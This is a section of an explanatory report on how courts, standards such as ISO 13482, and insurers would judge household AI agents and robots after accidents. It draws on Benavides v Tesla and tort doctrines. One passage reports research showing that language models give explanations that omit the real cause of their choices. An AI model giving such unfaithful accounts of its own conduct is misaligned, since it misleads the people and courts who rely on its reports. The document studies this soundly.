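The manufacturer can reply to the toddler's lawyer that its robot met the technical standard for machines of its kind. Companies follow technical standards by choice unless a law or contract requires them to. The main one for household robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. How much this reply helps the manufacturer depends on what the standard requires and how much weight a court gives it.

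### ISO 13482 and its second edition

ISO published the first edition of ISO 13482, its safety standard for "personal care robots", in 2014. It covers robots that carry people, physical assistant robots such as exoskeletons, and mobile servant robots, which fetch and carry things. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), the hazards it addresses include battery charging, the robot's motion, wrong autonomous decisions and people's failure to notice the robot.

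ISO appears not to have updated the standard by mid-2026, although some writers say it did so in 2025. At that time, ISO's page for the new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, still showed a final draft "in the approval phase". ISO had registered that draft for approval on 24 July 2025. The confusion may come from DIN's *Robotics*, a project page from the German standards body, which labels the draft "ISO/FDIS 13482:2025". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from October, still cites the 2014 edition.

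The draft second edition that ISO (2024) circulated for comment would extend the standard to service robots at work as well as at home, drop robots that carry people, and add clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and riding in lifts. It excludes toys, medical devices, anything faster than 20 km/h, and the robot vacuums and mowers that other standards already cover. But a robot with several uses comes under the standard if any one of them does, so a machine that vacuums and folds laundry would be covered.

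The new edition would not apply to robots built before its publication, so a family that bought a humanoid in 2026 would have one built to the 2014 edition at best. Neither edition covers software that runs a home's taps and heating without a robot.

### From a hazard to a safety function

ISO 13482 relies on a general method for machinery, ISO 12100, which takes a designer through five steps:

1. Describe the machine's intended use, the people near it and the misuse a designer can foresee.
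2. Identify the hazards.
3. Estimate each risk from how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, including whether the person could avoid it.
4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable.
5. If it is not, change the design. If that is not enough, add safeguards, and use warnings only for the risk that remains. Then assess the risk again.

The 2024 draft applies this order of preference to most of the hazards it covers, including sharp edges, extreme temperatures, noise, falling over, dropping a load, collisions, navigation errors and mental stress.

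**Contact.** A robot that helps someone out of a chair has to touch them, so the standard cannot forbid contact. The draft has separate clauses for collisions and for contact that forms part of the robot's work. *Physical AI* describes a more detailed method in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that share a space with workers. It distinguishes a brief knock from a squeeze that traps part of the body, and it relates the speed of a knock to the force on the body. The calculation treats the body as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision, which gives a maximum speed of

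$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_H m_R}{m_H + m_R}$$

Here *F* is the force limit, *k* the stiffness of the body part, and $m_H$ and $m_R$ the effective masses of the person and the robot. If an adult's abdomen has a force limit of 220 newtons and a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, and $m_H$ is 40 kg, a robot arm with an effective mass of 4 kg could move at up to about 1.2 metres per second, and a 10 kg arm at up to about 0.8.

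These limits were meant for adult workers. If a designer changes only the person's mass, from 40 kg to 15 kg for a child, the permitted speed rises slightly, because a lighter body moves away more easily. The designer must also lower the force limit, but the specification gives no limit for children. The ISO 13482 draft does tell designers to consider whether certain standard figures, such as how fast people approach a machine, suit children and elderly people.

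A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button, whereas a protective stop happens automatically, for example when a sensor detects someone too close. Machines can cut the power at once, brake first and then cut it, or brake and keep the power on. A wheeled robot can usually do any of these safely, but a legged robot may fall over if it loses power.

Agility Robotics' new warehouse humanoid, the Digit 5, stops or sits down to avoid hitting people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. The article still describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots.

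A safety function is a protective action, such as stopping a robot's arm when it presses too hard. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) explains that engineers rate how often such a function fails dangerously, using either a "performance level" or a "safety integrity level". Performance levels run from *a* to *e*. At level *d*, which is common for machines that can cause serious injury, the function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

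If 10,000 robots each work two hours a day, they run for 7.3 million hours a year, and level *d* would allow up to seven such failures in that time. Each failure leaves the robot without that protection, but an injury can happen only if somebody is in the way.

An assessor typically reviews the design documents or source code and then tests the machine. The rating covers only the functions the engineers chose to include, and it is much easier to calculate for a force sensor and a brake than for a model's judgment of what is happening in a kitchen.

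### Other standards and laws for homes

In a release on LiveNews.co.nz, the International Federation of Robotics lists safety standards among the challenges holding back humanoid robots. Several documents cover part of what a household agent does.

| Document | Status | What it covers | Main gap for a household agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Published; voluntary | Servant, assistant and person-carrying robots | Software without a robot |
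| ISO 13482, second edition | Final draft in mid-2026 | Service robots at home and at work | Software without a robot; robots built earlier |
| UL 3300 | Published in the US; voluntary | Shock, fire and mechanical injury from service, education and entertainment robots | Dangers elsewhere in the home |
| IEC 60335 series | Published in many parts | Shock, heat, fire and moving parts in appliances, including vacuums, hobs and water heaters | Generally makes no allowance for children playing with an appliance |
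| ISO 25785-1 | In development | Industrial robots that must actively balance, such as those with legs | Homes |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Due to apply from 20 January 2027; binding law | Machinery, including machines whose behaviour changes through learning | Excludes many electrical household appliances, which other EU laws cover |

ISO is also drafting *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a standard for requirements that service and industrial robots share. In April 2026 it was still a working draft. Its scope excludes dangers from handling hazardous loads such as molten metal or acid. The exclusion might also cover a pan of hot oil.

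The Machinery Regulation is the only law in the table. If a manufacturer designs a machine to learn, it must assess how the machine's behaviour could foreseeably change after sale. An outside body must check certain machines that use such learning for safety functions. Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows the standard is presumed to meet the Regulation's corresponding requirements. The ISO 13482 draft has an annex for this purpose. A company selling a home robot may first have to establish whether the robot is machinery or an excluded appliance.

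### The bath and the pan under these standards

ISO 13482's headings don't quite fit the danger in the bath case. The draft treats extreme temperatures as something the robot emits, like noise, but the hot water came from the home's boiler. The clause on autonomous decisions fits better, because the agent decided how hot "toasty" should be.

The risk assessment should have caught the danger anyway. *Physical AI* notes that the requirements for a kitchen robot depend on its intended use and the hazards its designers identify, and the same goes for a robot that runs baths. The survey's hazard record lists who could be hurt, what triggers the harm, which signals reveal it and how bad it could be. For the bath, these might be a frail bather, water above 44°C, a temperature reading at the tap, and a third-degree burn. The designer could then add a function that shuts the hot tap at 44°C. That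 function would usually need to meet about level *d*, because the injury is severe and the bather can hardly escape it.

A manufacturer that advertised its robot for running baths but never considered scalding would therefore have applied ISO 13482 poorly, even though the standard does not set a water temperature. If software runs the bath through a smart tap, without a robot, ISO 13482 does not apply. The IEC 60335 series covers the water heater, but not how the software interprets a request for a "toasty" bath.

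In the pan case, the robot could comply with every document in the table. It hit nobody, stayed upright and burned no one with its own surfaces. These documents constrain force, heat, stability and stopping, but none appears to require a robot to recognise a hazard that somebody else created. The ISO draft concerns hazards "associated with the use of these robots". It defines a hazardous obstacle as one that can cause harm if the robot touches or hits it, so the pan counts only if the robot might knock it over. The clause on awareness is about people noticing the robot. Researchers have built benchmarks for recognising household hazards, but none of these standards requires a manufacturer to pass one.

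The answer changes if the manufacturer sells the robot for watching the kitchen. Missing the pan would then be a failure in the robot's intended use, and a risk assessment should cover it. So the manufacturer's description of the product affects what the standard requires, much as its promises affect whether it has a duty to the child.

### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

A court could find the manufacturer negligent even if its robot met every relevant standard. The leading American authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, in which Judge Hand held that a trade's custom did not excuse tugs that lacked reliable radios. A gale off New Jersey in March 1928 had sunk two of the coal barges they were towing, and with working radios the crews would have been warned in time.

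Custom still counts as evidence. In *Trimarco v Klein* (1982), a tenant in New York was badly cut when the glass door of his bath shattered. Landlords had commonly been replacing such doors with safety glass, and New York's highest court held that a jury could consider this when deciding whether his landlord had been careless. But the jury also had to decide whether the custom was reasonable.

Courts can treat a voluntary technical standard as evidence that a precaution was practical and that careful companies took it. A company that complied with the standard can also use it as some evidence that it was careful. In *Wilkes v DePuy*, an English case about a hip implant, the judge thought that compliance with regulatory standards could be powerful evidence of a product's safety but was not an automatic defence.

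Hurwitz and Lu (2026) argue in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that custom deserves weight largely because it reflects what a trade has learned from experience, and that a new industry such as AI has learned little. This is a strong objection to relying on the customs of humanoid makers, but a weaker one to relying on the parts of ISO 13482 that draw on decades of experience with brakes, batteries and machine guards.

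### When the law adopts a standard

A standard carries much more weight in court when a legislature or regulator makes it compulsory. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law can establish breach without separate proof that the conduct was unreasonable, if the law was meant to protect people like the claimant from the type of harm they suffered. In *Martin v Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights a statute required was negligence in itself. The claimant still has to prove that the violation caused the injury.

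A violation of a rule may have no link to the accident. In *Brown v Shyne* (1926), a patient sued a practitioner who had treated her without a medical licence, and the court held that the missing licence did not prove careless treatment. Courts may also excuse a violation when obeying the law would have been more dangerous, as the court did in *Tedla v Ellman* (1939) for two people who walked on the wrong side of a road.

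This doctrine is of little use in cases about household robots, because the United States has no mandatory federal standard specifically for them. A plumbing rule could matter sooner. The International Plumbing Code, a model code that many American states and cities adopt, requires a device that limits bath water to 49°C. If the resident's bath lacked one, the claim would most naturally be against whoever installed the bath, since the rule governs plumbing work. A robot manufacturer could argue that the installer was at fault, but it could not assume that every old house has the device.

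Even a compulsory standard is normally a minimum. A bath at 48°C would comply with the plumbing code but could still badly burn a frail person who stayed in it. Similarly, under the Restatement (Third)'s rules on product liability, a product that violates a safety law is defective with respect to the risk that the law addresses. Compliance is evidence that the product is not defective, but a court may still find that it is.

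European law gives companies slightly more protection. Under the new product liability directive, a manufacturer can avoid liability if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. This defence does not cover compliance with a voluntary standard, nor does it excuse a missing temperature limit, since no law requires manufacturers to leave one out.

### Hurwitz and Lu's 107 cases

To find out how courts use standards, Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability". After a manual review, they had 107 reported cases with a relevant discussion of standards, involving products from ladders and forklifts to cars. One of them and a research assistant summarised each case. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro then looked for further patterns and wrote a first draft of the survey, which the same author revised.

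They conclude that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive and that non-compliance is rarely sufficient by itself. This is a qualitative judgment, since they do not count how often each side won, and they warn that their sample is not comprehensive. Reported cases also leave out most settlements, where a certificate may carry more weight because neither side wants to risk a trial.

Individual citations need some care because ChatGPT was used. It was asked to look for invented cases, but one footnote still cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which seems to merge two cases that other footnotes cite separately. The main conclusion is more secure because it agrees with *The T.J. Hooper* and both Restatements.

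The survey is most useful on how the same standard can help or fail depending on what a lawyer wants to prove.

In *Sappington v Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeal court let claimants show that a safer design had been feasible by citing a standard published after the machine was made. But in *Fillingane v Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's highest court held that a standard from 1975 did not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. If the second edition of ISO 13482 sets a stricter requirement, the family of a child hurt by a robot made in 2026 could use it to argue that the manufacturer could have met that requirement, but they would need other evidence that the manufacturer knew of the danger.

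A standard must also apply to the defendant. Some courts have rejected workplace safety rules in cases against manufacturers because those rules bind employers. A household agent may involve a model developer, a manufacturer and a rental firm, and each can argue that a standard was written for one of the others.

In strict liability cases, courts disagree about whether a jury should hear that a product complied with safety standards. In *Sullivan v Werner* (2023), a case about a mobile scaffold, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court excluded this evidence from a design claim. It reasoned that compliance is evidence of the manufacturer's conduct, while the jury has to judge the product. California allows evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing what a safer design would cost. A robot manufacturer could therefore be allowed to show the jury an ISO certificate in California but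 not in Pennsylvania.

Complying with safety standards can help a company avoid punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, because it suggests that the company did not knowingly ignore a danger.

### Why early AI standards will mostly serve experts

Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to enter trials mainly through expert witnesses. Few jurors can judge how a company tested a model. An expert can use a standard to explain what competent testing involves, and a judge can use it to check whether the expert has a recognisable method.

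Experts will also disagree about which standard applies. The toddler's expert might rely on a general standard for managing AI risks, while the manufacturer's relies on ISO 13482. When no standard fits, some courts let experts use one they consider equivalent if they explain why. These courts may exclude an expert who lists a standard but never applies it to the facts. In the pan accident, the family's expert would probably do better to re-create the accident with a dummy than to cite ISO 13482, which has little on hazards that other people create.

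Some AI standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, set requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A manufacturer could meet these requirements and still sell a robot that does not react to toddlers, so lawyers would argue over the manufacturer's meeting records and test reports.

*Benavides v Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, shows that a standard can have only a modest effect. The judge allowed Tesla to cite SAE J3016, which classifies driving automation by level, to show that its system needed a driver's constant supervision. In August 2025 the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

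### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a specified standard. Its main attraction is that engineers would know before a sale what they have to do. Without one, a company can pass every available test and still lose a lawsuit because a jury, after seeing the injury, decides it should have taken another precaution. Another jury might reject the same claim. Large companies can cope with that uncertainty more easily than a start-up selling its first 100 robots.

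A safe harbour would also give companies a reason to follow voluntary standards and pay for outside testing. Ingold's tiered scheme uses this incentive by sparing compliant companies from strict liability.

Some laws already protect manufacturers that meet safety standards. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question, but the claimant can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate. Michigan gave makers of federally approved drugs nearly complete protection but has since repealed it. Federal law can also override a state claim. In *Geier v American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint.

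There are good reasons for a safe harbour, but ISO 13482 is a poor basis for a broad one. It had no new edition for at least 12 years, while robots went from fixed programs to models that interpret vague requests. It does not specify how hot a bath should be, and it appears not to cover a pan that somebody else left on the stove. A manufacturer with full protection would have no legal reason to address either problem. Companies that help write a standard might also resist adding costly requirements to it.

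A narrow, Texas-style presumption would be more sensible. It should apply only when the standard sets a measurable limit for the risk that caused the injury and an independent tester has checked the robot against it. A manufacturer could then rely on a tested limit for contact force if its robot bumped into someone, but not in the pan case.

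## How a court would reconstruct and judge an agent's conduct

An adult would have to bring the toddler's claim in the pan case, most likely against the manufacturer. If the manufacturer had advertised the robot as monitoring the kitchen, the claim should reach discovery, when each side can demand documents and data from the other. Otherwise, an American judge might well dismiss the claim for lack of a duty before anyone looked at what the robot had recorded.

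At first, the family knows only that the robot went past with the laundry and that the oil burned the child. They don't know why the robot did nothing about the pan.

### The record

Several kinds of record could settle this, and different people hold them.

| Record | What it could show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and temperature readings | Whether the pan and the child were in view together | The robot; perhaps the manufacturer's servers |
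| Labels the software gave to objects | Whether it registered hot oil and a child | The robot; perhaps the manufacturer's servers |
| Commands and settings | What the owner asked for; whether anyone had muted warnings | Manufacturer; the owner's phone |
| Software and model versions | Which program was running, and what the last update changed | Manufacturer and model developer |
| Remote-operator sessions | Whether an employee saw the pan, and what they did | Manufacturer or its contractor |
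| Reports from other homes | Whether the company already knew of the problem | Manufacturer |
| Data from the stove and other devices | When the burner came on | The family; other companies |

A real robot may keep only some of this, because video takes up a lot of space and families dislike having it stored. The robot may overwrite the video within days.

The crash behind *Benavides v Tesla* shows how much the record can matter and how hard it can be to get. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, reached down for it, and drove through a junction into a parked SUV. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected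 a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV. The car sounded no alarm and never used its emergency brakes. The toddler's family would hope to prove something similar about the robot.

Tesla told the claimants that it did not have the crash data. According to The Spokesman-Review, a hacker working for the claimants then recovered the data from a chip in the car, and Tesla later said the data had been on its own servers. Electrek (2025) reports testimony from the claimants' expert that Tesla had received the data within minutes of the crash. A family with a robot may not be able to hire a hacker, and if the data exists only on a company's server, a hacker could not recover it from a chip in the robot.

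### When records are missing

In American federal courts, Civil Rule 37(e) applies when a party loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit and that can't be replaced. If the manufacturer was careless, the judge can do only what is needed to repair the damage to the family's case, such as letting jurors hear that the video is gone. If the manufacturer meant to keep the video from the family, the judge can tell jurors to presume that it was unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against the company. State courts have their own rules. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that a family in another Florida case has asked for that severest penalty, alleging that Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of impact tests.

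The duty to keep records normally begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the robot wipes its video every night and the company first hears about the burn a week later, the company hasn't breached that duty by losing the video, so the family's lawyer should write to the company on the first day. Rule 37(e) also doesn't apply if the robot never recorded anything. The family could argue that a careful company would have kept enough data to learn from accidents, but that is a claim about design, which is harder to win.

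English courts can draw similar inferences. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. When the goldsmith failed to produce them, the court told the jury to presume they were of the finest quality. The new European directive on product liability also includes a presumption against companies that fail to disclose evidence.

### Asking the robot why

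The family could also ask the robot why it walked past. It might answer that the pan looked empty.

A household robot's own explanation of its conduct would be weak evidence of the cause. A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by generating words that fit the question and the records it has been given. It has no dependable access to the computation that moved the robot, and in some robots a separate model controls the movement. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, but nobody has shown that a newer model's explanation reliably gives the real cause.

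Notes that a model writes while it works are better evidence than an answer it gives months later, perhaps after an update. If a note written at the time mentions a child beside hot oil, the manufacturer can hardly argue that its software missed the child. Notes that don't mention the victim or the hazard are harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to detect them or detected them without recording it. In the household tests by Chang and colleagues, the models' notes left out the victim and the hazard in nearly half of the harmful attempts.

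Yao thinks courts should not examine the model's internals either, because research on interpreting neural networks is not yet reliable enough for a trial to depend on. Yao would rely on the interaction log instead. But the log shows only what happened, so experts have to rerun the scene without the child to learn whether the child's presence affected the robot's behavior.

### Replaying the scene

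The cheapest way to test how the software would have responded to a different scene is to edit the recorded images and feed them back into it. This works until the software chooses a different action, because the recording shows only what the robot saw as it kept walking. After that point, the experts need a simulator, or a real kitchen with a pan and a dummy.

They also need the version that was running at the time of the accident. The manufacturer may have updated the robot ten times since, and the model developer may have retired a model that ran in its data centre. Even the right version may behave differently from one run to the next, since some models select outputs partly at random and small changes in light or timing alter what the cameras record.

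A judge then decides whether the jury may see the results. In *Benavides*, Tesla's expert drove a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo towards parked targets to show that no car of that year would have prevented the crash. Judge Beth Bloom required "substantial similarity", meaning a re-creation must match the accident closely enough for a fair comparison. She excluded the tests done in daylight at 25 mph, in which the car approached another vehicle from behind. In the real crash, the car hit the side of an SUV outside the lane, at night and at about 62 mph.

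The judge allowed the night tests at about 60 mph, although none of them used a Tesla and the test cars had their driver-assistance systems switched off. The parties disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled parts of Autopilot, so she left the jury to decide whether cars with those systems off were a fair match for McGee's.

A court taking this approach would probably exclude a test of the pan case run in a bright kitchen with an adult-sized dummy. Similarity is also harder to judge for a robot than for a car's brakes, because a detail that wouldn't affect a person looking for a toddler, such as a patterned tablecloth, could change what a vision model detects.

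### What a 3% failure rate proves

If the experts stage the accident 300 times and the robot passes the pan without a warning in nine of them, the observed failure rate is 3%. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 5.5%.

The manufacturer will point to the 291 successes. They also help the family's case, because they prove that this robot, with these cameras, was able to warn about this pan.

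The rate also shows what earlier testing would have found. If each run has an independent 3% chance of failing, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is

$$1 - 0.97^{n}$$

The chance of seeing the fault at least once is about 46% in 20 runs and 95% in 100. A manufacturer that staged such a scene 100 times would very probably have found the fault, but could have missed it in good faith after only 20. The jury would have to decide whether 20 runs were enough for a robot sold to watch a kitchen.

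The amount of harm the failures cause would also matter. In the invented household from the earlier Hand formula example, a child is near an unattended hot pan 20 times a year, each time with about a 1 in 4,400 chance of a burn, and a warning prevents 80% of burns. Across 10,000 such homes, a 3% failure rate means 6,000 missed warnings a year and roughly one extra burn, with an average loss of $40,000. Under the formula, a repair costing $20,000 a year would be worth making, but one costing $1 million a year would not.

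A 3% failure rate neither proves breach by itself nor excuses the run that hurt somebody. The average may also be the wrong number, so a family whose blinds were closed that evening should ask for the failure rate in a dark kitchen. If the blinds were closed in only ten of the 300 runs, and all nine failures were among those ten, that rate is about 90%.

Replay can help with causation too, but it takes many runs. If an update raised the failure rate from 1% of runs to 3%, about two thirds of the new version's failures would not have happened without it, which is enough to find, on the balance of probabilities, that the update caused the failure. But a difference between three failures in 300 runs and nine in 300 could well be chance. The experts would need perhaps a thousand runs of each version to be reasonably sure. The family would still have to show that somebody would have heard a warning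 and reached the child in time.

### Letting the accident speak

Many families could not pay for thousands of runs, but the law has an old rule for people who cannot find out what went wrong. In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a merchant's window onto a man in the street. He could not say what anybody upstairs had done, but the court thought that barrels do not fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. This rule, *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), generally lets a jury infer negligence when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence and the defendant was probably the negligent party. Many courts also ask whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm.

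Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, applies res ipsa loquitur to machines. He argues that a claimant can prove fault from circumstances, like any other fact, and that a machine's detailed logs provide better circumstantial evidence than most accidents do. Other scholars doubt that anyone could find the fault among millions of lines of software, but courts have dealt with deadly software before without identifying the faulty line. Casey therefore sees no need to replace negligence with strict liability, or to give machines blanket protection once they pass some safety threshold.

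Casey's main example is Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist in San Francisco. In December 2017 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, began to change lanes at 12 mph, returned to its original lane and knocked him over. The police blamed Nilsson. He sued General Motors the next month, and his complaint accused the car itself of driving negligently. Casey thinks this was probably the first such claim in an American court. A log of where the car was and what it had detected could show whether it had time to see him.

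The inference works fairly well in the bath case. If the log shows that only the agent touched the taps, that the water heater was working normally and that the bath reached 60°C, the most likely explanation is careless design or testing. The inference fails in the pan case because unattended pans also burn children in homes without robots, where the usual explanation is a careless adult.

Logs can narrow the possibilities when several people affected events. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Events in a home are harder to reconstruct. A visitor may have turned the pan handle outwards, the owner may have told the robot to be quiet, or the toddler may have come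 in after the robot left. The robot records only what it can sense, so any of these could be missing from its log.

Judges also limit when jurors may infer negligence. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports that a Florida appeals court ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist whose bike had tipped over and hurt his passenger. The trial judge had wrongly told jurors they could infer he was negligent unless he proved otherwise.

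### Operational agency

*Operational Agency* proposes a more structured way to infer human fault from a machine's design and records. After an accident, a court would examine the AI system's goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, its predictive processing for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. A causal graph would then connect the system's acts to the developers, deployers and users whose choices shaped them. The proposal treats this as a legal fiction and would not make the AI a legal person.

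For the laundry robot, a court would look at how strongly the design favoured finishing the chore, whether the software predicted that the child might touch the pan, and whether that prediction could trigger a warning. If the software predicted the burn but could not warn anyone, the company's fault would be easy to see.

The scheme has weaknesses in a negligence case. Intent is irrelevant to negligence, so goal-directedness matters only as a clue to how the company set priorities. A robot that predicts very little would seem to lack foresight, which could favour a company that built a less perceptive machine. A safety architecture shows how much care the company took, but a court would still need a comparator to decide how much it should have taken. The graph is useful for setting out who did what, but an arrow from the robot's silence to the burn does not prove causation, which depends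 on whether a warning would have worked.

### Experts and evidence made by machines

Experts would have to explain most of this to the jury. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side calling an expert must show the judge that it is more likely than not that the expert is qualified, the method is reliable and the testimony will help the jury. In *Benavides*, Mary Cummings, one of the claimants' experts, believed that McGee's confusion about Autopilot had led to the crash, but she conceded that she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. An expert who says that parents relax when a robot is advertised as watching the kitchen should expect the same challenge, and a survey of parents would help to answer it.

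The robot's labels, such as "child, 93%", are a model's conclusions, unlike a temperature reading, which is a measurement. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, points out that nobody can cross-examine an AI. Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI's output, but does not clearly apply when a party presents the output without an expert.

A proposed Rule 707 would close that gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to such output. The committee's May 2026 draft would also ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works. But the committee did not recommend adopting it, and in June its parent committee sent it back for more study, according to Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. A later Law360 report, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking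 Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The delay should not hurt the toddler's family much, because they would probably call an expert anyway. They also don't need the label to be accurate if they offer it only to show what the software had registered. Accuracy would matter more if the manufacturer used a label such as "pan, cold" to prove that the oil was harmless.

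### Hindsight

Jurors at trial already know that the oil burned the child. Kamin and Rachlinski tested the effect of such knowledge in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) by asking people about a city's precaution against flooding. Only 24% of those deciding in advance thought the risk justified paying for it, but 57% of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to take it. An instruction warning people about hindsight made no significant difference.

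Tesla's supporters make this objection to the *Benavides* verdict. The claimants argued that the car should also have had a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that these features were not customary in 2019, and that such braking could make a car stop for threats that aren't there and cause a rear-end collision. The Chamber represents businesses and shares the brief with an insurers' association, so neither is neutral. But a robot that warns people involves a similar trade-off, because people learn to ignore it after false alarms.

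A judge could reduce the effect by having jurors decide on liability before they see photographs of the burn. The experts could also show the jurors recordings of many test runs, including the harmless ones, so that the accident does not look inevitable.

### What courts have decided so far

Few cases about automated systems have reached a verdict, and claimants have mostly aimed at the company's design, warnings or care.

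| Case | What the claimant challenged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Nilsson v General Motors* | The car's own driving | Settled in 2018 |
| *Hsu v Tesla* | Tesla's conduct, including negligence | Verdict for Tesla, April 2023 |
| *Benavides v Tesla* | Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings | $243 million verdict, August 2025; on appeal |
| *Garcia v Character Technologies* | A chatbot's design and the company's care | Most claims survived an early challenge in May 2025; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |

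Justine Hsu hurt her face in a 2019 crash while using Autopilot. Tesla argued that she had ignored the manual, and the jury found for the company (Fortune, 2023). Later in 2023, another jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. The driver in that crash had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was different because the victims were not in the car. They had not agreed to anything or ignored a manual, and the same would be true of a toddler injured by a household agent.

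Judge Bloom dismissed the *Benavides* claims of a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, but let the claims about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings go to trial. The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports Tesla's share of the compensation as $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The jury assessed the product's design and, in deciding on warnings and punitive damages, the company's conduct. The car's failure to brake was evidence for these claims, but nobody asked the jury whether the car had driven as a reasonable person would.

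Some of the evidence about Tesla came from the car's records, which showed that in three months McGee had triggered 23 "strikeouts" for not paying attention. Tesla had recorded these without significantly restricting his use of Autopilot. A household robot's log could likewise be used against its manufacturer if it showed that the owner had left hot oil unattended 30 times and the company had done nothing with the information.

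Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The appeal was still pending on 9 July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) last updated its case page. Other cases end without a judgment, such as another lawsuit over an Autopilot death that Tesla settled in September 2026, according to Carscoops.

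The *Garcia* case also ended before trial, in a settlement. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a companion chatbot. In 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims continue. For that ruling the judge had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true, so she made no finding that the chatbot or the company had done anything wrong.

None of these cases involved a household agent, and no court appears to have ruled yet on the standard of care for one.

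### A verdict in the pan case

Suppose the log shows that the robot's software labelled both the hot pan and the child but had no way to turn those labels into a warning. The company's documents show that it tested the robot's balance thousands of times and never ran a test with a child near a stove. According to a burner log, the owner was out of the kitchen for six minutes, but the owner was in the next room and would have heard a shout.

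A jury could reasonably find from that evidence that the manufacturer was careless in selling the robot to watch a kitchen, and that a warning would probably have prevented the burn. The verdict would concern the company's testing and design, and the main evidence against the company would be that the robot walked past the stove. The jury might put 30% of the fault on the manufacturer and 70% on the owner. If it valued the injury at $400,000, the child would collect $120,000 from the manufacturer under several liability.

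The result could be reversed by a single log entry showing that the toddler came into the kitchen a minute after the robot had left. If a careful adult carrying the laundry would have had no reason to speak up about the pan when no child was there, the manufacturer should then win, however poor its testing was.

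## How insurers assess household agents

Most accidents at home never reach a jury. If a robot floods a bathroom, the owner will probably call an insurer, whose staff must work out what happened long before any court does. By then, the insurer has already decided whether its ordinary home policy covers the agent, what to charge and what conditions to set. After paying a claim, it decides whether to recover the money from someone else, such as the manufacturer.

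### What an ordinary home policy covers

A home policy usually combines two kinds of cover. Property cover pays for damage to the policyholder's own house and belongings from causes such as fire or escaping water. Liability cover pays other people for injury or damage that the policyholder is legally liable for.

Insurers wrote most of these policies before anyone could buy a humanoid robot, but that doesn't necessarily hurt the owner. Garlick reports in *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves* that Andrew Hill of the insurance broker WTW thinks many policies apply whether a person or an autonomous system caused the loss. Others still require a human act. Hill advises testing a policy against a specific loss instead of asking whether it covers "AI". He was discussing business policies, but the advice suits families too.

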